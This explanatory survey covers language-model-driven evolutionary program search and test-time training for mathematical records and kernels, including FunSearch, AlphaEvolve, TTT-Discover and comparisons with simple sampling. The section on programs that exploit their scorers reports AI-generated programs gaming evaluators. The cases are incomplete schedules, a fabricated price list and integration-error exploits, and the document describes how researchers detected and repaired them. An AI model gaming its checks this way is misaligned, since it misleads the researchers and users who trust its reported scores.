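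People can also read the programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one of them split the 12 coordinates into four groups of three, and that rotating the three coordinates within any group left the object unchanged. They then restricted the search to objects with this kind of symmetry, which left far fewer candidates. Largely as a result, the proven lower limit on the factor by which cap sets grow with each added dimension rose from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The true factor could still be anywhere between that and the proven upper limit of 2.756.

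### From millions of samples to thousands

FunSearch used on the order of a million samples from a small, fast model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), needs only thousands.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Model samples | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | no benefit | better results |
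| Contents of the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, their results, instructions and background |
| Evaluation of one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |

AlphaEvolve lowers N, the number of candidates in the budget formula, but raises g and e, the computation needed to generate and evaluate each one. The total is not necessarily smaller. Evaluating a million programs for 20 minutes each would take about 330,000 hours of computation. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours on one AlphaEvolve program, so 3,000 programs would take 300,000 hours. Most problems need far less computation than these limits. The comparison also doesn't explain why thousands of samples are enough, because the model, the prompt and the size of the programs all changed together.

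AlphaEvolve combines a fast model, which supplies many ideas, with a stronger and slower one. It saves computation by testing each new program on easy cases first and running harder tests only if the program does well on those. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

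### Programs that search for the answer

Even a fast language model takes far longer to write a program than an ordinary computer takes to change one point in a set and check the result. When checks are quick, a conventional local search may test thousands or millions of times as many candidates for the same money.

In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the language model writes a program that searches for a solution. The program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and gets the score of the best object it finds. If it can test 50,000 candidates a second, one model call leads to five million tests, and a thousand calls lead to five billion.

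Each new search program starts from the best object found so far, and AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that improve on it. Programs that make large, rough changes tend to do well at first, and later ones make small adjustments suited to the problem. The final object may come from a chain of different programs. This makes it hard to explain how the search found it, although mathematicians can still study the object itself.

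Search mode is useful for solutions that have no short description. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build an object directly work better when the best object is highly symmetric, and that custom search programs work better otherwise.

### Results on 67 mathematical problems

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In most of the problems, the goal is to find the best possible value of some quantity, which mathematicians narrow down with an upper and a lower bound. AlphaEvolve can improve one of the bounds by finding a single good example, but improving the other requires a proof that covers every possible example, which AlphaEvolve does not provide.

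It rediscovered the best known solution to most of the problems and improved on several. The table shows some of the improvements.

| Problem | Better | Previous best | AlphaEvolve | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation problem | lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 0.4% |
| Second autocorrelation problem | higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 8% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | under 0.001% |
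| Difference bases | lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 0.7% |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 | 0.2% |

The first problem amounts to finding how low the peak of the distribution of a sum can be when its two numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval half a unit long. Earlier researchers had found good distributions by numerical search. Georgiev and colleagues described their method to AlphaEvolve, which evolved search programs that found better distributions. Another mathematician later tried a range of other optimization methods and could not improve on the result.

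The second problem shows the effect of a longer run. A quick experiment raised the bound to 0.8962, but two other researchers independently reached 0.9016 with methods that follow the slope of the score. Georgiev and colleagues then let AlphaEvolve run for several more hours. The programs it evolved also used slopes, along with other tricks, and reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. They expect that more steps would improve the bound further.

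AlphaEvolve did less well when it had to find a rule that works at every size. One problem asks how to slide n thin triangles over one another to cover as little area as possible. For particular values of n, AlphaEvolve in search mode beat a known construction by the mathematician Uri Keich within one or two hours. When the team asked for a readable program that works for any n, the results were worse than Keich's construction for large n. They improved only after the team suggested his construction in the prompt as a starting point.

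The method also needs a score that rewards partial progress. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders gave better results sooner than the obvious score, the number of touching pairs. Small movements usually leave that number unchanged.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need new, deep insights. This is a judgment from experience, since nobody can say in advance which problems need such insights. It also applies to only one method, used with 2025 models. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős problems came from a different method, which used long reasoning and formal proof.

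### More threads and cheaper models

The team used the first autocorrelation problem to measure how computing power affects the search. They ran AlphaEvolve with 2, 5, 10 and 20 parallel threads, each of which requests new programs and evaluates them. Runs with 20 threads beat the previous record much sooner than runs with two, but made more model calls in total. If ten times as many threads reach the record five times sooner, for example, they make twice as many calls.

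The likely reason is that evolution is partly serial. Twenty threads write their next programs at about the same time, so none can build on what the other 19 are about to find. Two threads working for longer can base more of their programs on recent results. The measurements are noisy, and the average for 20 threads comes from only ten runs.

In a comparison of two models, the cheaper one cost about 15 times less per token read and 30 times less per token written, but needed about twice as many calls. If the calls are of similar length, its total bill is between a fifteenth and a seventh of the expensive model's. Running the cheaper model many times was the cheapest way to beat the record, costing a few dollars in model fees.

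On harder problems the gap in the number of calls tended to be wider, and in one case the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so a lower price could not make up for the difference. Still, adding some calls to cheap models sometimes gave better results than using only expensive ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model produces ideas that are worse on average but different, which adds variety to the population.

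### What experts contribute

Small hints sometimes improved AlphaEvolve's results a lot. One problem asked for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid, whether in the set or not, has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. In a q-by-q grid where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q of the q² points. The team then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how. For q = 10,201, that is about a million points instead of about 94,000. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out roughly that many, and eventually matched the known bound.

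A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to n. Its score is the square of its size divided by n, and lower is better. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} works for n = 6 and has a score of 16/6, or about 2.67. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 by itself, but it reached 2.6390 after the team gave it, as a hint, code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets.

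In the team's experience, AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it. The team usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but some of its members knew the system well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes them spending many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer it toward valid solutions. A discovery therefore takes human work that a count of model calls leaves out.

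### Simpler searches with the same budget

A record-setting solution does not show how much evolution contributed, because the same model might have found it without the evolutionary loop. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. They compared it with two simpler methods that used models from the same family, the same prompts and $20 per problem.

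The first method samples programs independently and keeps the best. The second samples a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. It builds on earlier programs, but a program's score does not affect its chance of appearing in the next prompt. The table gives results for five of the nine problems. AlphaEvolve's figures are only for reference, since it probably used a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

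| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Batches | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation problem | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation problem | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
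| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the ranking could change with more runs. The batch method's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from showing the model working programs, and that elaborate rules for choosing them add little at this budget. The batch method took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because the programs in a batch can run in parallel.

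The choice of prompt could easily have reversed such a comparison. ShinkaEvolve found the best known result for circle packing in all three runs with its standard prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

Changing the candidate space improved the result more than changing the search method. On a problem called the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions that was also easier to optimize. All three methods lowered the bound to 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large.

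The design of the evolutionary loop may still matter on some problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open-source system, which beat ShinkaEvolve and a similar program called OpenEvolve on six of nine problems at equal budgets.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

Researchers usually compare evolutionary systems by the number of programs they generate, but some programs take many more tokens to generate than others. In an IBM study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. They used records of 600 runs, all with the model gpt-5-mini, in which three evolutionary systems each made 40 runs of 200 steps on each of five tasks. For comparison, they also sampled 8,000 programs independently for each task.

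Generating an independent program took 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. Generating a program in an evolutionary run took 16,000 to 39,000, about six times as many on average, because the prompt includes the current program and some earlier ones, which grow longer as the run goes on. When both methods generate the same number of programs, evolution therefore uses about six times as many tokens.

In the table, a ratio of 1.05 means that evolution's best score was 5% higher than that of independent sampling. The table gives a range where the three systems differed. The figures exclude programs that exploited flaws in the scoring.

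| Task | Tokens per evolved program, relative to an independent one | Score ratio, equal programs | Score ratio, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Sending data between clouds | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling work for language models | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

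With equal tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and system, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. Evolution won by 23 to 28% on the other three, all Heilbronn problems, in which the program places points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues found that revising a good program kept producing gains on this task. Gideoni and colleagues' results fit this, since independent programs did worst on Heilbronn triangles and the batch method matched AlphaEvolve.

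Correcting for tokens changed the results less than the sixfold difference in price would suggest. It reduced evolution's average advantage from 9% to 7% and raised the number of pairs within 5% from 11 to 12. Independent sampling was already close to its limit on most tasks, so extra attempts added little. The last doubling of the samples raised the best score by 0% to 3.6%.

This also means the comparison favors sampling, as Oved and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison had to stop when the independent programs ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens, which covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. Evolution was still improving at that point, so its advantage is probably greater with larger budgets.

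The results also vary with the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar pattern on the two mathematical tasks, where evolution's advantage was 17 to 26% on Heilbronn triangles and 1 to 7% on circle packing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, evolution's advantage averaged 30% for the same number of tokens. Its advantage on sending data between clouds, which had been close to zero, rose to more than 50%.

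An advantage of 5% can also matter in mathematics. Four of the five records in the earlier table beat the previous best by less than 1%. If independent sampling falls 4% short, it finds no record, however little it costs.

### Several short runs or one long one

In an earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the IBM team studied a related choice between a few long runs and many short ones. A budget of 8,000 programs allows one run of 8,000 steps, 40 runs of 200, or anything in between. The team used up to 40 runs of up to 200 steps to find the best split for smaller budgets. With about 800 programs for the language-model scheduling task, the system EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

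The number of runs can even change which system looks best. On the task of sending data between clouds, EvoX had the lowest average score per run of the three systems, but the highest score when only the best of 40 runs counted. Its scores evidently vary a lot from run to run, so it suits someone who can do 40 runs better than someone who can do only one. Most papers report between one and three runs.

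### Programs that exploit their scorers

The more runs a researcher makes, the more likely one of them is to exploit a flaw in the evaluator. In database transaction scheduling, a system called AdaEvolve at first appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of five, but its best program scheduled only one transaction from each of three workloads of 100. The scorer checked for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones.

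The score was 1,000,000 divided by (1 + total running time). A complete schedule from EvoX took 227 units of time and scored 4,386, while the three-transaction schedule took 46 and scored 21,277. After Oved and colleagues excluded incomplete schedules, AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02. Removing this exploit changed the results far more than counting tokens did.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with this exploit. A researcher who picked one of the 40 at random would have a 5% chance of seeing it, and one who picked ten would have a 44% chance. One who took the highest-scoring result from all 40 would be certain to select the exploit.

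Evolutionary search also spreads an exploit once one appears. In independent sampling, a program that exploits the evaluator has no effect on later programs. In an evolutionary run, its high score puts it into later prompts, and the model writes variants of it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same trick, and more than a third of all candidates had the score that trick produced. The chance that a bad candidate passes therefore rises during the search, although the earlier formula for imperfect evaluators treated it as fixed.

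Other tasks had similar flaws. A program for sending data between clouds supplied its own false price list, and the simulator used it to calculate the bill. In a task that involved scheduling work for language models, the best program in 22 of 120 runs answered only about 2% of requests, though a separate check on the success rate kept these programs out of the results. The two mathematical tasks had no such cases because their evaluators checked the whole answer.

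Georgiev and colleagues saw the same behavior in AlphaEvolve and call it the "cheating phenomenon". Some of their evaluators checked a condition such as "this function is never negative" only at a finite number of points, so a program could violate the condition between those points. In the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve kept producing highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because of errors in the numerical integration. They later avoided this by allowing only functions made of a fixed number of flat steps, which a computer can integrate exactly.

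A program can also be selected by luck if its score is noisy. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for the best way to combine several calls to a small model on competition mathematics. The searches tested each design only a few times and chose the one with the highest measured accuracy. The chosen designs' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new problems, and all of them did worse than a simple majority vote. Testing the most promising designs again before choosing one gave a better result.

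Repairing the evaluator can be most of the work. The mathematician Gergely Bérczi used AlphaEvolve on an open question about singularities, the points where a shape defined by equations crosses itself or has a sharp corner. A standard procedure simplifies such points step by step, and he wanted a function whose value falls as the procedure advances, which would prove that the procedure eventually stops. Bérczi (2026) reports in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* that early programs exploited the evaluator by using a quantity that counted the steps taken so far. Such a function can keep falling even if the singularity gets no simpler.

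Bérczi removed such clues from the input, and over about eleven experiments he repaired the scoring and added harder test cases. One evolved function met his condition on all 71 cases, but he then found counterexamples to the general rule it suggested. He extended the test set to 100 cases, including the counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve found a new function that passed them all. He presents the new rule as a conjecture, because passing 100 tests does not prove that it always holds.

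## Training on a problem while searching it

An evolutionary search with a frozen model improves only the prompts. Test-time training also updates the model's weights during the search, using the model's own attempts at the problem. These updates make the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well.

A model that trains on a single problem only has to learn to solve that problem, whereas Jones's Hex networks had to learn to play any position that might come up. But solving that one problem has to be worth all the computing power used in training, unless the model also learns something that helps with other problems.

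### Training for the best attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, because people will use the trained model many times. Someone trying to set a record needs only one excellent solution. Suppose a safe approach always scores 1.0, while a risky one scores 1.5 once in a hundred attempts on average and zero otherwise. Ordinary training favors the safe approach, because its average score is about 67 times higher. But 512 attempts at the risky approach have a 99% chance of scoring 1.5 at least once.

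Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, present a system designed for this goal, TTT-Discover. For each solution that the model starts from, training tries to increase

J = log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward of an attempt, E is the average over the attempts the model might make, and β sets how strongly high rewards count. Dividing J by β puts it on the same scale as the rewards. The result is close to the ordinary average when β is near zero, and it approaches the highest possible reward as β grows. In the example, the safe approach gets 1.0 for any β. The risky one gets 0.03 with β = 1 but 1.04 with β = 10, which reverses the preference.

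Each update weights attempts in proportion to e^(βR). No fixed β worked well on every task. If β is large early on, a few lucky attempts dominate the update and make training unstable. Later, when improvements are tiny, a small β gives all attempts almost equal weight, and the model stops learning. TTT-Discover therefore chooses a new β for each group of attempts, so that the KL divergence between their weights and equal weights is log 2. This is as uneven as giving half of the attempts equal weight and the rest none.

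For example, if 63 of 64 attempts score 1.00 and one scores 1.05, the best attempt gets about 31% of the weight. It would get the same share if it scored 1.005, because β would then be ten times larger.

### How a run works

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A run has 50 steps of 512 rollouts each, or 25,600 attempts in total. In each step:

1. The system picks eight earlier solutions from an archive.
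2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve on each of them.
3. The evaluator scores all 512 attempts.
4. The system updates the weights once. It trains only a small set of added weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
5. The best two results from each starting solution go into the archive, which keeps about the top 1,000.

The choice in step 1 follows a variant of PUCT, the rule that guides tree search in AlphaGo Zero:

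score = Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n).

Here Q is the best reward the system has reached starting from this solution, whereas AlphaGo Zero uses the average. P is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, T counts all the starting solutions used so far, and n counts how often the system has used this solution or its descendants. A solution and its descendants never appear in the same batch, which keeps the eight starting points different.

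### Results with 25,600 attempts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model. On some tasks they also ran OpenEvolve, the open-source evolutionary system, with the same number of attempts. Two of the tasks involve kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Two others come from AtCoder programming contests, and one is to write a program that removes measurement noise from data on gene activity in single cells.

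| Task | Better | Best human result | Independent attempts | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation problem | lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation problem | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip (microseconds) | lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
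| MLA kernel on an AMD chip (microseconds) | lower | 1,654 | 2,286 | – | 1,669 |
| AtCoder contest 39 | higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (millions) | higher | 847.7 | 772.4 | – | 848.4 |
| Noise removal, blood cells | higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Noise removal, lung cells | higher | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

TTT-Discover did better than independent attempts on every task. It set new records on most of them, but not on the MLA kernel or the second autocorrelation problem, where AlphaEvolve's 0.961 is still better. In circle packing, a run with a smaller model only matched the best known results.

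TTT-Discover's gain over independent attempts varies widely between problems. On the Erdős problem, independent attempts beat AlphaEvolve's bound of 0.380924 and achieved about two fifths of TTT-Discover's improvement on the best human result. On the TriMul kernel, the best program from independent attempts was 4.6 times slower than TTT-Discover's.

The comparison with OpenEvolve is less informative because the service that ran the model limited the prompt and answer together to 32,768 tokens. OpenEvolve's prompts grow very long, so many of its attempts reached the limit before the model finished its answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original system, and they acknowledge that this put OpenEvolve at a disadvantage. The token limit may explain why OpenEvolve did worse than independent attempts on the Erdős problem.

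Some of the records also depend heavily on how the evaluator measures quality. The noise-removal program includes steps that directly optimize the benchmark's measure, and a biologist who reviewed it warned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights. The TriMul kernel stores some numbers at lower precision. The contest rules allow this, but the organizers say it could cause numerical problems in full-scale use.

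### What the weight updates added

Unlike independent sampling, TTT-Discover reuses earlier solutions and updates the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated these two effects on the TriMul kernel, using 25,600 attempts for each version. The times come from their own test setup, so they differ slightly from the official ones above.

| Training | Starting solutions | Best kernel (microseconds) |
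|---|---|---|
| Adaptive β | chosen from the archive | 1,203 |
| Fixed β | chosen from the archive | 1,484 |
| Average reward | chosen from the archive | 1,986 |
| None | chosen from the archive | 2,061 |
| Adaptive β | always the original | 5,274 |
| None | always the original | 5,352 |

Reusing solutions made the best kernel 2.6 times faster even when the model's weights were frozen. Updating the weights as well made it another 1.7 times faster, enough to beat the best human kernel. Without reuse, the updates barely helped, presumably because a model that always starts from the original program must make every improvement in a single attempt.

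The training objective also mattered, since ordinary training on the average reward was hardly better than no training. This comparison covers one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not tune the weaker versions separately, but it is their clearest evidence that updating the weights improves results beyond search alone.

### Equal samples and equal computation

A run costs about $500, or two cents per attempt, assuming an average of 3,000 tokens of prompt and 16,000 of output. That covers running and training the model but not running the programs, each of which may take up to ten minutes on the mathematical tasks. If all 25,600 took that long, they would need about 4,300 hours of computing time.

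An attempt that the model also trains on takes about four times as much computation as an independent attempt. This estimate follows the rule of thumb, used by Snell and colleagues, that training on a token takes three times as much computation as generating it. The ratio is closer to three if the system trains only a small set of added weights. A fair comparison would allow perhaps 75,000 to 100,000 independent attempts. The extra attempts would be unlikely to close a 4.6-fold gap in kernel speed, but they might matter on the Erdős problem, where the gap is 0.00003.

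Storing experience in written notes may take less computation than storing it through weight updates. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) presents a method that keeps the weights fixed and turns earlier attempts into lessons and strategies for later prompts. The method scored better than test-time training in every setting tested, across five mathematical tasks, three models and two search systems. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B in the TTT-Discover system, it used 83 to 85% fewer operations than test-time training, even counting those for writing and reading the notes.

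Training therefore took about six times as many operations in that test. The difference in time was smaller, with the notes cutting running time by 48 to 58%, not counting evaluation. This is probably because a model has to generate text one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently, but can train on all the tokens of a finished attempt at once.

### Hill sampling

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested an even simpler method with a frozen model. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edited versions of the best program so far. If the best of these scores at least as well as the old program, it replaces it. The search keeps only this one program, so it is a very simple form of evolution.

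The researchers tried it on circle packing, the Erdős problem, and a problem about sets of whole numbers whose members give many distinct differences but few distinct sums. They used a different model for each task, usually ran each method three times, and gave every method the same number of attempts.

| Task | Better | Model | Attempts per run in the comparison | Best result from hill sampling | AlphaEvolve |
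|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | higher | gpt-oss-20b | 12,800 | 2.635983 | 2.635863 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 5,120 | 0.380898 | 0.380923 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | OLMo-3.1-32B | 38,400 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |

The circle packing result was a record among published methods, but it beat the previous record by less than 0.00000001. A longer search found the best Erdős result after about 36,000 attempts. On the sets problem, hill sampling did no better than the other methods, possibly because the starting program misled the model. That program searched whole numbers below 250, while the best known solutions use numbers that can run into the millions. A run with another model and a hint about the range of numbers reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score.

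Beck and colleagues also tried to improve hill sampling on the Erdős problem by keeping several good programs, adding deliberately different ones, dividing the search into separate populations, or showing the model its programs' output. None of these helped, which fits Gideoni and colleagues' results.

The researchers trained the model with evolution strategies. This method makes 64 copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and moves the original weights toward the noise that led to better scores, without the usual calculation of how each weight affects the result. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best one, the conflict that TTT-Discover's objective is meant to avoid. Keeping the noise but turning off learning gave better best scores, and ordinary independent sampling did better still. Rewarding each copy for the best of eight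 programs did not solve the problem, and adding the updates to hill sampling did not help.

These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, which calls hill sampling a better alternative to training. Evolution strategies have to find a useful way to change more than 20 billion weights from a few dozen scores per update, while TTT-Discover's updates use information about every token of every attempt.

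On the Erdős problem, a frozen model with a simple search comes close to one that updates its weights. Beck and colleagues reached a bound of 0.380882 using hill sampling with gpt-oss-20b. TTT-Discover's published bound of 0.380876 is better, but it came from a much larger model. Beck and colleagues did not run TTT-Discover themselves, and they did not test GPU kernels, where updating the weights made the largest measured difference.

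### Frozen and updated models side by side

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison because it can run the same evolutionary search with or without reinforcement learning. The researchers tested two small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, using three runs per setting and 512 programs per step in both modes. They report that updating the models' weights gave consistently better results on four mathematical problems. But the 8-billion-parameter model also beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing with its weights frozen, so that record did not depend on updating them.

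They then froze a model after training and used it in new searches. Its scores improved faster than the original model's and ended up better, both on the same problem and on others. The model had apparently learned something general about improving programs from training on one problem. If that holds more widely, one training run can serve several problems. The benefit disappeared when every attempt during training started from the same program, much as it did in TTT-Discover's experiment with the kernel.

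Training can also teach a model to return programs unchanged instead of trying to improve them. When a program is close to the record, most changes make it worse, so leaving it unchanged usually earns a higher reward. Wang and colleagues therefore give a negative score to any program that is already in the collection.

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the widest range of methods. The paper's own system, also called CURIO, adds an exploration bonus to TTT-Discover's reward. A small extra network learns to predict how the model's internal state changes from one token to the next. A token earns the bonus when it isn't the model's first choice and the network predicts the change badly.

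SimpleTES was the strongest frozen method overall in their tests. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes it as one model refining several solutions in parallel, with a separate history for each. It divides its budget among parallel searches, rounds and attempts per round.

The table gives averages over three runs with about 25,600 attempts each. The goal of the Hadamard problem is to find a 29-by-29 grid of 1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant.

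| Task | Better | Model size (billions) | Independent attempts | SimpleTES (frozen) | TTT-Discover | CURIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 8 | 0.381091 | 0.381006 | 0.380995 | 0.380932 |
| | | 14 | 0.381119 | 0.381009 | 0.380979 | 0.380919 |
| Third autocorrelation problem | lower | 8 | 1.5081 | 1.4951 | 1.4935 | 1.4846 |
| | | 14 | 1.5051 | 1.4879 | 1.4592 | 1.4578 |
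| Hadamard problem | higher | 8 | 0.5554 | 0.5776 | 0.5809 | 0.6048 |
| | | 14 | 0.5708 | 0.5902 | 0.5864 | 0.6061 |
| Noise removal, lung cells | higher | 8 | 0.6382 | 0.7118 | 0.6468 | 0.7165 |
| | | 14 | 0.6576 | 0.6966 | 0.7012 | 0.7218 |

TTT-Discover beat SimpleTES in 12 of 14 cases across six mathematical tasks and noise removal. But with the smaller model, the gain on the mathematical problems in the table was small. On the Erdős problem, switching from independent attempts to SimpleTES improved the score about eight times as much as switching from SimpleTES to TTT-Discover. With the larger model, TTT-Discover's weight updates added more on the third autocorrelation problem and nothing on the Hadamard problem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that equal numbers of attempts do not mean equal amounts of computation. SimpleTES might therefore catch up in some of these cases if it could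 use the computation that TTT-Discover uses for training.

Weight updates can also make a search worse. With the 14-billion-parameter model, ThetaEvolve with training did worse than independent attempts on four of the six mathematical problems.

CURIO outperformed TTT-Discover in most comparisons, including tests with a 235-billion-parameter model, where it raised the Hadamard score from 0.785 to 0.928. Some of its apparent lead may come from a weak baseline. On the Erdős problem with the 8-billion-parameter model, CURIO averaged 0.380932, while Feng and colleagues' own runs of TTT-Discover averaged a slightly worse 0.380995. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues report the same 0.380932 for TTT-Discover with a model of that size.

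### Problems where no attempt earns a reward

Updating the weights should help most when the evaluator gives graded scores and the best solution takes many improvements to reach. Speeding up a kernel fits this description, because each faster version earns a higher reward and gives the next attempts a better starting point. In circle packing, however, updating the weights barely improves on the results of a frozen model.

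If all attempts score zero, the model has nothing to learn from. TTT-Discover's update gives every attempt the same weight, so it favors none of them, and CURIO discards such groups altogether. When answers can only be right or wrong, the model also has no reward to train on until its first success, which ends the search. If one attempt in a million is correct, 25,600 attempts have a 2.5% chance of success whether or not the system is set up to train. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore limit their method to graded rewards.

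AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, gets around this by training on other problems. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, it prompts a language model to produce easier problems related to the target theorem, then trains on them with reinforcement learning. Nobody has to supply solutions to the new problems, because Lean can check any proof the system finds.

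Suppose the model proves the target once in a million attempts but the easier problems once in 20. A thousand attempts at the easier problems then produce about 50 proofs to learn from. If training on them raises the chance of proving the target to one in a thousand per attempt, the model needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of success, instead of 2.3 million.

Wang and colleagues cite AlphaProof as evidence that more training of this kind can improve results beyond what a frozen model achieves with more search. The method depends on finding problems of the right difficulty, because an easier problem may not require the idea the target needs, and one that does may be just as hard to solve.

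## Whether training finds solutions that sampling cannot

After reinforcement learning, a language model usually solves more problems on its first attempt than its base model did. Training may have given it solutions that the base model could not produce, or it may have raised the probability of solutions that the base model already produced occasionally. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2, it greatly reduces the sampling needed, but someone with enough computing power could have found the same answer by sampling the base model a few hundred times. The base model's chance of solving a problem must be practically zero for training to find a solution that sampling cannot.

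Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether training finds solutions that sampling cannot. Most of their experiments use verifiable rewards, meaning a program checks each attempt and rewards the model if the final answer is right.

### Curves that cross

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training adds new solutions, the trained model should keep its lead in pass@k however large k gets, but if training only makes the base model's existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up as k grows. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with k between 128 and 1,024.

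The trained models led at k = 1, but as k increased, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems.

Coverage also fell as training went on. The table shows this for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

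| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 training steps. The next 300 steps raised the success rate with one attempt by 3.2 points but lowered it with 256 attempts by 4.4 points. Even on the training problems, the model's coverage was lower at the end of training than at the start.

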